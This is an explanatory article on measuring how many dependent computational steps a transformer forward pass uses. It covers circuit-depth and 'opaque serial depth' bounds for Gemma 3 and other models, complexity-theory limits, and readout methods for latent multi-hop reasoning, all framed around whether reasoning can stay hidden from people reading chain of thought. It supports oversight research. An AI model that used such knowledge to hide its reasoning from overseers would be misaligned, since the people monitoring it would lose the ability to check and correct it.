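# Measuring how many dependent computational steps a transformer forward pass uses

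## Dependent steps and the transformer forward pass

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to these probabilities. To generate longer text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and starts another forward pass.

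A transformer forward pass runs through a fixed stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Some operations in the stack form a chain, in which each one needs the result of the one before. Others are in different layers but don't depend on each other. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain. It affects which problems a model can solve in a single pass, and it also matters for oversight. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from the argument that a transformer can only carry out sufficiently long serial reasoning through the text it writes, where people can read it. The length at which this applies depends on how many dependent steps fit inside one pass.

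### From tokens to a prediction

The network first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each input token. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position keeps a vector of this length through every layer, and every component adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

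A layer has two sublayers. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and then adds a weighted sum to the stream at *i*:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the content of the stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from a match score between one vector computed at *i* and another computed at *j*. The second sublayer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

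Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer *l* in four lines:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at all positions as it enters layer *l*, and Norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Together, the lines give $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$. After the last layer, the network multiplies the normalised stream by an output matrix to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

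Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. A late layer can therefore use the result of the layer just before it, a result from thirty layers earlier, or the raw input. Elhage and colleagues show this by multiplying the matrices through, which gives "virtual weights" that directly connect any two layers, however many lie between them.

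### Why chains have a maximum length

An L-layer transformer runs 2L sublayers in sequence. Each sublayer reads only the input embeddings and the outputs of earlier sublayers. Any path that information takes from input to output therefore visits sublayers in the order they run, each at most once, and passes through at most 2L of them.

Attention also moves information between positions, but it does not get around this limit. The attention sublayer of layer 5 can copy something from position 3 to position 900 in one step, but it copies what position 3 held before that sublayer ran. A relay from position 3 to position 500 and then to position 900 therefore needs two attention sublayers in different layers. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers, allows at most 192 sublayers in a row whether the prompt has ten tokens or a thousand. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to work on at once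 but does not lengthen the chain. Recurrent networks pass a state from each token to the next, so their longest path grows with the length of the text, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lifts the limit. Each forward pass outputs a token that becomes input to the next pass, and this is the only way a late layer's result can reach an early layer. (Later passes also attend to the internal vectors at earlier positions, but each sublayer reads only what lower sublayers have written.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat generation as one large computation in which copies of the network feed later copies. If a model with 192 sublayers writes a hundred tokens and then its answer, the answer comes out of the 101st copy and the longest path crosses 19,392 sublayers. However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits from one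 copy to the next.

### Three quantities that share the name "depth"

A dependent step is a computation that needs the result of an earlier one, so the two cannot run at the same time. A step in a late layer is not necessarily dependent. If an MLP in layer 40 uses only the original token vector, it could have done the same work in layer 1. A path can go through each sublayer or around it along the residual stream, so even at a single position, a transformer with $L$ layers has $2^{2L}$ paths from input to output, and the shortest passes through no sublayers.

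Architectural depth is the longest chain of dependent steps that a network's structure allows. A transformer with L layers has an architectural depth of 2L sublayers, whether or not it has been trained.

Task depth is a property of the problem, defined as the fewest dependent steps in which any algorithm of reasonable size can solve it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors would speed up only the easy puzzles. The definition limits the algorithm's size because an exponentially larger computation can often be shallower. In the extreme case, a table listing the right answer to every possible input would make any problem look shallow.

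Used serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that the answer relies on in one forward pass. It is a property of a trained model on a particular input, and it is hard to measure.

Used serial depth can never exceed architectural depth when both are measured in the same unit. For a single question, however, task depth sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on used serial depth. A model may take a long route where a short one exists. It may also take fewer steps than the task needs in general, because seriality describes the general case and particular instances may well have parallel solutions, as Liu and colleagues stress. The training data may even have contained the answer. A correct reply to a question that seems to need three steps therefore does not show that the model took three.

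### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A short prompt illustrates the difficulty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A network could produce this answer in at least three ways.

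The serial way takes two factual lookups, or hops. The network first retrieves the state that contains Dallas, then the capital of that state. Texas is the bridge entity, or intermediate answer. The second lookup cannot start until some representation of Texas is in the residual stream, so the chain has two dependent steps.

A stored association reaches the same answer in one step. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so training may have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". This is a shortcut, which answers a multi-step question without computing the intermediate results. It should work well for Dallas but badly for a village that few people have written about.

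The remaining mechanism adds up independent votes. The word "capital" raises the scores of all capital cities, "Dallas" raises the scores of names that have to do with Texas, and the residual stream sums the two contributions. With invented numbers:

| Candidate | From "capital" | From "Dallas" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sacramento | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Houston | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Austin wins, although neither contribution depended on the other and no component retrieved the capital of Texas. The model performed two operations, but the longest chain of dependent operations has length one. The method works here because Austin is the only candidate that both contributions favour. Elhage and colleagues found that independent contributions can be too crude to rule out wrong combinations. In their one-layer models, a single attention head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep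 … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

All three mechanisms produce "Austin", so we cannot distinguish them by the output. The usual next step is patching, which replaces an activation (an intermediate vector or number the network computes) in one run with the activation from another run. If the output changes, the answer relied on something the replaced activation carried.

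Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this when they suppressed the components that represented Texas in the Dallas run and switched on those for California, which they had identified from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that on its own. The added votes are harder to rule out, because a California signal that favours Californian names would also yield "Sacramento" when added to the vote for capitals. Two further interventions are ambiguous in the same way. When they suppressed the Dallas components, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the components that promote capitals, it gave completions that were not capitals. Both results fit two votes as well as a chain that has lost one of its inputs. After also tracing the connections between components, they concluded that a real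 two-step route exists in this model alongside a shortcut.

### Eight pointers in three rounds

A question's task depth may be less than its wording suggests. The obvious algorithm for an eight-hop question takes eight dependent steps, but a better one may need fewer.

Take a hundred numbered boxes, each with a slip inside that names another box. Somebody starts at one box, call it $s_0$, and wants to know where eight slips in a row lead. Opening one box at a time takes eight lookups, and each depends on the one before. Pointer doubling gets there in three rounds, provided that all boxes can work at the same time:

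| After round | Every box holds the address | Box $s_0$ points to |
|---|---|---|
| start | one link ahead | $s_1$ |
| 1 | two links ahead | $s_2$ |
| 2 | four links ahead | $s_4$ |
| 3 | eight links ahead | $s_8$ |

Each round replaces the address in every box with the address stored at that location. After round 1, $s_0$ holds the address of $s_2$, and $s_2$ holds the address of $s_4$. After round 2, $s_0$ holds the address of $s_4$. In general, *k* links take about $\log_2 k$ rounds. This method requires more total work, here 300 lookups instead of 8, but a transformer can do it easily because it processes all positions in parallel anyway. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow *k* such links in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is five layers for eight links.

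Not every long chain can be shortened this way. Doubling works because a table of two-link jumps is no bigger than a table of one-link jumps. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries covers every case. A cell's state after two steps depends on five cells and needs a table with 32 entries. After four steps it depends on nine cells and needs 512 entries, and after eight steps it depends on 17 cells and needs 131,072. The tables grow exponentially with the number of steps, and complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no other shortcut of manageable size exists either.

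Doubling also requires every pointer to be available in every round. In round 1, for example, box $s_2$ must find what lies two links ahead of it, before the computation has established that $s_2$ is on the route. A prompt that lists all the links meets this requirement, because each link has its own token position and each position can do its own lookup in the same layer. The task that Sanford and colleagues study is of this kind.

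Doubling is harder to apply to facts that a model learned in training. These facts are stored in the weights, and as far as anyone can tell, the model retrieves a fact when it is given the subject. Consider the question "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", where Bob's family and their employers appear only in the training data. To use doubling, the network would have to look up the boss of every possible mother before it knew which one was Bob's. Something similar might be feasible for the capitals of the fifty US states, since the word "capital" could bring the whole list into the residual stream at once, but it is not feasible for millions of people.

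Some evidence suggests that the layer where a model stores a fact matters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, published by the research group EleutherAI, measured how many two-hop questions, like the one about Bob, transformers of different sizes can learn. The results favour the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer without written reasoning, but only once if it writes out the intermediate answer. This would be expected if the second hop happens in higher layers than the first and cannot use a copy of the fact stored in lower layers.

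Extra room for parallel work does help in practice. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes tests that padded the input with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) and had the model answer without writing any reasoning. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro went from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so its figures depend on a workaround that the author calls somewhat hacky. Filler adds positions but no layers, so the longest possible chain stays the same. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the gain comes from more parallel computation or from the added positions letting the model fit a chain into layers that would otherwise have been busy with something else.

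### What counts as one step

Anyone counting a network's steps has to define a step, even with full access to the network's internals, and layers are a poor unit.

One operation may be spread over several layers. For example, six consecutive MLPs could retrieve "Texas" from "Dallas", each adding more of the same answer without using what the previous ones added. This would involve six layers but only one dependent step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this in *Circuit Tracing*, where they built a more legible stand-in for a model's MLPs out of features, units that mostly respond to one recognisable concept each. They let every feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, and report that this greatly simplified the resulting diagrams.

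A single layer also runs many operations at once. In the stand-in model, about a hundred features are active at each token position, and an entire attention head or MLP block plays many unrelated roles across different texts. So the statement "layer 20 does the capital lookup" describes, at best, one of the things layer 20 does.

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows that a computation can have more operations than dependent steps. They gave an 18-layer model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with the single token "DAG". Their diagram of the computation has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path runs through features that promote the right letter in the right position, and the three meet in features that promote the whole of "DAG".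 The computation has at least three intermediate results, one for each letter, but no letter depends on another, so the chain from word to letter to acronym is two steps long.

Measuring the depth of the architecture raises the same problem of units. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether normalisation should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer with many heads is deeper than a matrix multiplication. They avoid the question by measuring depth in elementary operations on two numbers, which complexity theorists call circuit depth. This makes different architectures comparable, but a single factual lookup takes many elementary operations, so circuit depth cannot be converted directly into a number of hops.

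## The most dependent steps an architecture allows

The ceiling of 2L sublayers depends on what counts as a sublayer. Each layer of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has one attention operation, one MLP and four normalisations, one before and one after each of the two. Counting the normalisations as sublayers triples the ceiling. The layers also differ, since most attend to only a limited number of previous tokens and a few attend to the whole text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these choices by using circuit depth, which counts elementary operations.

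### Circuit depth

A circuit here is a diagram of a computation. Numbers enter on input wires, each gate performs one operation on the numbers it receives, and no wire leads back to an earlier gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, and gates that apply a function such as an exponential or a square root to a single number. Every gate counts as one step, and the depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. A computer with one processor for every gate would need that many time steps to run the circuit.

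Many circuits compute the same function, and some are deeper than others. The definition takes the shallowest:

$$D(f_\theta) = \min_{C \in \mathcal{K}}\; \max_{P \in C}\; |P|$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. The maximum is the number of gates $|P|$ on the longest path $P$ in a circuit $C$, and the minimum is the smallest such number over all circuits in $\mathcal{K}$.

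Without the size limit, a lookup table could set the minimum depth. The vocabulary of Gemma 3 has 262,144 tokens, so 18 bits identify a token and 180 bits identify a prompt of ten tokens. A circuit could store the answer to every such prompt and find the right entry in roughly 180 levels, however much serial work the network itself does. That table would need about $10^{54}$ entries, which the size limit rules out. For long inputs the limit hardly matters, because the depth of a table grows with the length of the input and soon exceeds the depth of the transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include the limit because future architectures could be much deeper with a similar number of weights. They acknowledge that other artificial circuits might still satisfy it, and suggest that people who base decisions on the measure consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

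Nobody knows a practical way to find the minimum for a real network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound, and the network's own operations form such a circuit once we split the large ones into two-input gates. The sums make this circuit deep. Adding *n* numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, which is 2 for four numbers and 11 for 1,152.

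Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on a tiny MLP with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each hidden layer.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
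| Total | | | | 9 |

Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the single input by its own weight, so it has nothing to add up. All four neurons work at the same time, so they take no more dependent steps than one would. A neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel, adds the products in two rounds, and applies a ReLU. The output neuron does the same without the ReLU. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the total would be 2 + 14 + 13 = 29 steps, about three times the depth for layers about a thousand times wider.

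### Opaque serial depth

This recipe gives the depth of one forward pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning runs many passes in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to know how much of the reasoning can be hidden, so they mark certain points in the computation as interpretable and define opaque serial depth as the depth of the deepest stretch between those points.

Their algorithm starts at a marked point and searches through the operations connected to it. For each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth found beyond it, and it stops along any branch that reaches another marked point. The bound is the largest total over all starting points. In an ordinary transformer every token is a marked point, so the search stays within one forward pass. The pass that produces the last token gives the largest total because its attention sums run over the most tokens.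 For ordinary transformers, opaque serial depth is therefore also an upper bound on the serial depth of one forward pass.

Some experimental models can break this equality because they pass a vector of activations to the next step instead of a token. If nobody can interpret those vectors, the search continues through them, and a thousand steps have a thousand times the depth of one forward pass. A person has to decide which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that choice to involve significant judgment. For Gemma 3, they mark the input and output tokens as interpretable.

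### The bounds for Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they treat, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 numbers per token. In 22 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens. One such layer costs 169 units. Attention accounts for 71 of these and the MLP for 28. The four normalisations take 68, since each must sum over all 1,152 numbers to find the size of the vector, and adding the two sublayer outputs to the stream takes the last 2. The other four layers attend to the full context of 32,768 tokens and cost 181 units each. Looking up the input token adds 19 units, and the final normalisation and output matrix add 29:

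$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 19 + 29 = 4{,}490$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same for the larger models, and also wrote a program that derives a bound automatically from a model's code:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand, full context | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

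The program's figures are 27% to 29% too high compared with the hand calculation because the program follows the order of operations in the code, which nobody chose for low depth. For example, a neuron may add up six products and then add a constant, the bias. Counting the bias addition separately gives a depth of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Treating the bias as a seventh term in the sum gives only 4, because seven numbers need three rounds of addition, just as six do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the excess because the program runs in seconds and a careful hand calculation can take hours.

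Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with width and context length. Doubling the layers of Gemma 3 1B, with the same mix of short-range and full-context attention, would add 4,442 units. Doubling its width would add about 210 units, because eight sums per layer would each take one more round. Doubling the context would add 8 units, because only the four full-context layers would have a longer sum. Gemma 3 27B has 2.4 times as many layers as the 1B model and 2.6 times the depth.

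Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer. The model had 28 layers and about as many active weights as Gemma 3 12B. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than dense ones, but some of the gap comes from the difference in layer count. With Gemma's 48 layers and the same depth per layer, the mixture-of-experts model would have a depth of about 7,000.

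### Redwood Research's variant

The unit still leaves room for choices. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bounds the same Gemma model under different rules. It still uses the longest path between interpretable points, but its gates can compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. The team prefers a fixed limit because "polynomial in the number of weights" is meaningful only for a family of ever larger networks, not for a single model.

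NLS depth, for depth separated by "natural-language-rooted" nodes, uses a rule about training to avoid the open question of what is interpretable. A token counts as an interpretable point if the model learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible in practice. A developer can therefore work out the depth before training starts.

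These gates do more work per unit. One gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which costs three units under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The activations in Gemma 3 are 16-bit numbers, so one 32-bit wire can carry two of them. Much of the normalisation can also run alongside other operations instead of before them. In the blog version of the paper, Redwood Research uses all three savings on Gemma 3 1B and gets 73 units for a short-range layer, 79 for a full-context layer and 32 for the output:

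$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

This is less than half of 4,490, though the network is the same. Redwood Research therefore advises companies with secret architectures to state their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same rules and the same effort to count both.

For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula, with width meaning the length of the residual stream vector:

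$$\text{NLS depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{context} \rceil + 17\right)$$

The four width terms come from four long sums in each layer. Attention uses one to prepare its inputs and one to produce its output, and the MLP uses one at its input and one at its output. The context term comes from the weighted sum over earlier tokens. Of the other 17 steps, 7 come from the sum that produces attention's match scores, if each head works with 128 numbers, and 2 come from the MLP being four times as wide as the stream. The remaining 8 come from the rest of the layer.

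In a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a context of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 units, for a total of 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the width would add 320 units, doubling the context 80, and doubling the layers 6,880. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, which is very close to the detailed count, though partly by luck, because the formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context.

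Among ordinary transformers, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, so it adds little to a plain layer count. It is more useful for unusual designs, though Redwood Research names some for which the measure is misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, uses the repetitive Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm to rescale small tables of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 units of depth, or 12,200 in total. But a run takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning worth worrying about. Redwood Research calls the high score a flaw in its definition of NLS depth. Leaving these runs out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long paths bypass them.

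Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case because it uses a form of attention that updates a running state from token to token. A parallel computer can reproduce the update without going through the tokens one at a time, but this requires extra depth. Redwood Research considers the extra depth a real concern for oversight, though probably a smaller one than the same depth from more layers.

The measure can also be too low for its purpose. Some text diffusion models revise a whole passage of tokens at every step. Their NLS depth stays low because each step ends in ordinary tokens, but Redwood Research expects their intermediate drafts to be much harder to follow than written reasoning.

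### Transformers as constant-depth circuits

Complexity theorists study the depth of a forward pass by keeping the network fixed, letting the input grow, and asking which problems become impossible. Their main reference point is TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may take any number of inputs, so adding up a longer list doesn't require more depth.

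Strobl's *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) recounts that Merrill and colleagues placed a simplified kind of transformer in TC⁰ in 2022, and that Merrill and Sabharwal did the same a year later for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precisions far beyond anything practical. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that transformers with constant precision drop to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, because they can no longer count without limit.

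No transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length in one forward pass. Liu and colleagues give the example of composing a list of shuffles of five objects into a single shuffle. The fastest known method combines neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies the same reasoning to deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Both conclusions depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

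These results are asymptotic, so we can conclude little from them about any particular model. They show that a fixed network must fail at some length, but not at which one. In the shuffle problem, one transformer layer could in principle carry out one round: attention brings two neighbouring shuffles together, and the MLP looks up their combination in a table of 120 × 120 entries. A list of 131,072 shuffles needs 17 rounds, and an 80-layer model could handle up to $2^{80}$ shuffles this way, or about $10^{24}$, far more than any context window holds. So even if the conjecture holds and the shuffle problem is outside TC⁰, an 80-layer network could in principle solve it at every length that fits in its context window.

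Trained networks fail much earlier. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on problems of this type with lists of 8 to 128 elements. When the networks had to answer in one pass, accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. Networks that wrote out the running result after every element solved all lengths. The collapse fits the theory, but it doesn't establish the architecture's exact limit, because training may have failed to find the pairwise method.

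### From the ceiling to the steps a model takes

Almost all of the 6,880 units in the bound on a forward pass are rounds of addition, so the bound doesn't show that a pass has room for thousands of reasoning steps. In the 80-layer example, each layer has 86 units, and 78 of them are rounds in which numbers are paired off and summed. Summing 8,192 products takes 13 rounds but produces only one entry of one matrix multiplication. The partial sums aren't intermediate conclusions, and no other part of the network uses them.

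If each hop needs at least one attention sublayer to bring the subject into place and one MLP to retrieve the fact, an 80-layer model can perform at most 80 hops in one pass. The conversion from 6,880 dependent steps to 80 hops depends entirely on that assumption. If each hop took five layers, the limit would be 16.

The figure also doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The program of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only the architecture, so it gives 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B both before and after training. If the weights of the last forty layers were set so that those layers added nothing to the residual stream, the answer would depend only on the first 22 layers, but the longest path that the program finds would still run through all the layers. Two models with the same architecture get the same bound even if one chains ten lookups and the other recalls every answer in a single step.

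The definition takes the shallowest reasonable circuit for the function, but a trained network may use a deeper one. For example, it might follow eight pointers one at a time when pointer doubling would take three rounds. The true minimum might therefore be lower than the serial depth the network uses. The published figures instead come from the network's own layout, with some regrouping of operations, so they can serve as a ceiling on used serial depth when both are in the same units.

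A task that needs more dependent steps than the ceiling allows is impossible in one pass, but such tasks are hard to find in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning as a problem that low-depth circuits probably can't solve in general, but this is a conjecture about how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, and it doesn't provide a number to compare with 6,880.

Statements by AI companies have the same limits. After press reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra might run some of its layers repeatedly, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of the model's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Redwood Research. This rules out an enormous jump in the number of dependent steps Astra could take per pass. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Redwood Research points out that the models just before Astra may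 have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. Even exact depths for Astra and GPT-4 would not show whether Astra uses more of its layers in sequence than GPT-4 did.

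## When an intermediate result first becomes readable

The bound on depth can't show whether a model works out Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin. One way to investigate is to compare the first layer where Texas appears in the activations with the first layer where Austin appears.

The search needs a readout, which is a method that turns an activation into a guess about what it encodes. A value is decodable, or readable, at a given layer and token position if the readout can recover it from the activations there. The first readable layer of an entity *e* at position *p* is

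$$\ell^*(e,p) = \min\{\ell : \text{the readout recovers } e \text{ from } h_{\ell,p}\}$$

where $h_{\ell,p}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position *p*. For a two-hop question, researchers compare this number for the bridge entity with the same number for the answer. They usually look for the bridge at the last token of the subject and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", those tokens are "Dallas" and "is". The network has read enough to identify the state once it reaches "Dallas", and it has to produce the answer at "is".

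### Ways to read an activation

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations with known labels. To look for US states, a researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each with the right state, and fits one set of weights per state, separately at each layer. For an activation $h$, the probe predicts the state $c$ with the highest score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias for that state. A state counts as readable at a layer if the probe's accuracy on new prompts is clearly above chance, which is 2% for fifty equally common states. Probes need a list of candidates in advance, so they suit small models trained on synthetic chains, where every intermediate value is known.

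The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and an entity counts as readable if its token ranks first, or among the top five or ten. The method assumes that a concept has the same direction in the residual stream at every layer, which is less accurate in earlier layers. Some researchers also use the logit lens to compute a depth score for whole models.

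The tuned lens corrects for that by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer and using $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ in place of $h_\ell$. It is trained to match the network's final output, which makes it less suited to finding intermediate results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared readouts on Anthropic's Claude models, using a question whose intermediate result is Mars and whose answer is red. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, crowding out "Mars". In the early layers, the lens had learned almost nothing except the offset, which is the same for every input.

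They propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. For each layer they measure how a small change in the residual stream changes the final-layer stream at the same and later positions, and average this over a thousand text samples:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The readout is then $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. The average is meant to capture what an activation generally makes the model likely to output, now or later, rather than only its effect on the next token of one prompt.

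Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to decode its activations. A researcher copies one activation into a second run of the model, at a placeholder token in a prompt such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio ...". The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied activation represents. An entity counts as readable if its name appears in the generated text, so the method also works for names that span several tokens.

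Changing the readout can shift the first readable layer by more than the gap between the intermediate result and the answer. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example with the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the intermediate result "spider" appears only after layer 26 and the answer "eight" appears at layer 29, a gap of about three layers. With the Jacobian lens on the same activations, "spiders" appears at layer 21, at least five layers earlier than with the logit lens, and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

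### The entity recall score

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, made an early attempt to measure this over many kinds of facts. Their internal entity recall score is the logit lens applied to a single token:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e) = \log\, \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell))_{\text{first token of } e}$$

$h_\ell$ comes from the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", that phrase is "the singer of 'Superstition'", and the target token is the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

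Because the score has no fixed threshold, Yang and colleagues replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", and counted how often the score for Stevie Wonder was higher with the right song. Chance is 50%. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 combinations of facts. At the best layer, the score was higher with the right song in 71% of cases for the 7B model, 72% for the 13B model and 78% for the 70B model. When they changed the relation instead of the song (to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", for example), the best rates were 63%, 64% and 76%.

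These rates are weaker evidence than they may seem. A rise in probability from one in a million to two in a million counts as a success, so the bridge need not rank near the top. In the 7B model, the 71% comes from layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. The score there is practically the model's estimate that the next word is "Stevie", and no later layer could use it for a second hop. The 63% for changed relations comes from layer 20, so later layers could still perform one.

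### From order to dependence

Suppose that a readout recovers Texas from layer 10 onwards and Austin from layer 20 onwards. The usual argument for serial computation then goes:

1. Texas is readable at layer 10, so the network has computed it by then.
2. Austin is readable only from layer 20, so the network computed it later.
3. Texas came first, so the answer depends on it.

A probe can read Texas from a network's activations even if the network never computed it. A probe trained on prompts about American cities may learn to label activations that encode "Dallas" as Texas. The probe's own weights then store the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it may predict Texas from the raw token vector, before the first layer has run.

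With Patchscopes, the model can also do the lookup during decoding. The activation from layer 3 may encode only Dallas, but in the second run it passes through further layers, which can retrieve facts about Dallas and produce "a city in Texas". The estimate of the first readable layer is then too early. The logit lens adds no layers and the Jacobian lens adds one fixed matrix, so both are much less prone to this error.

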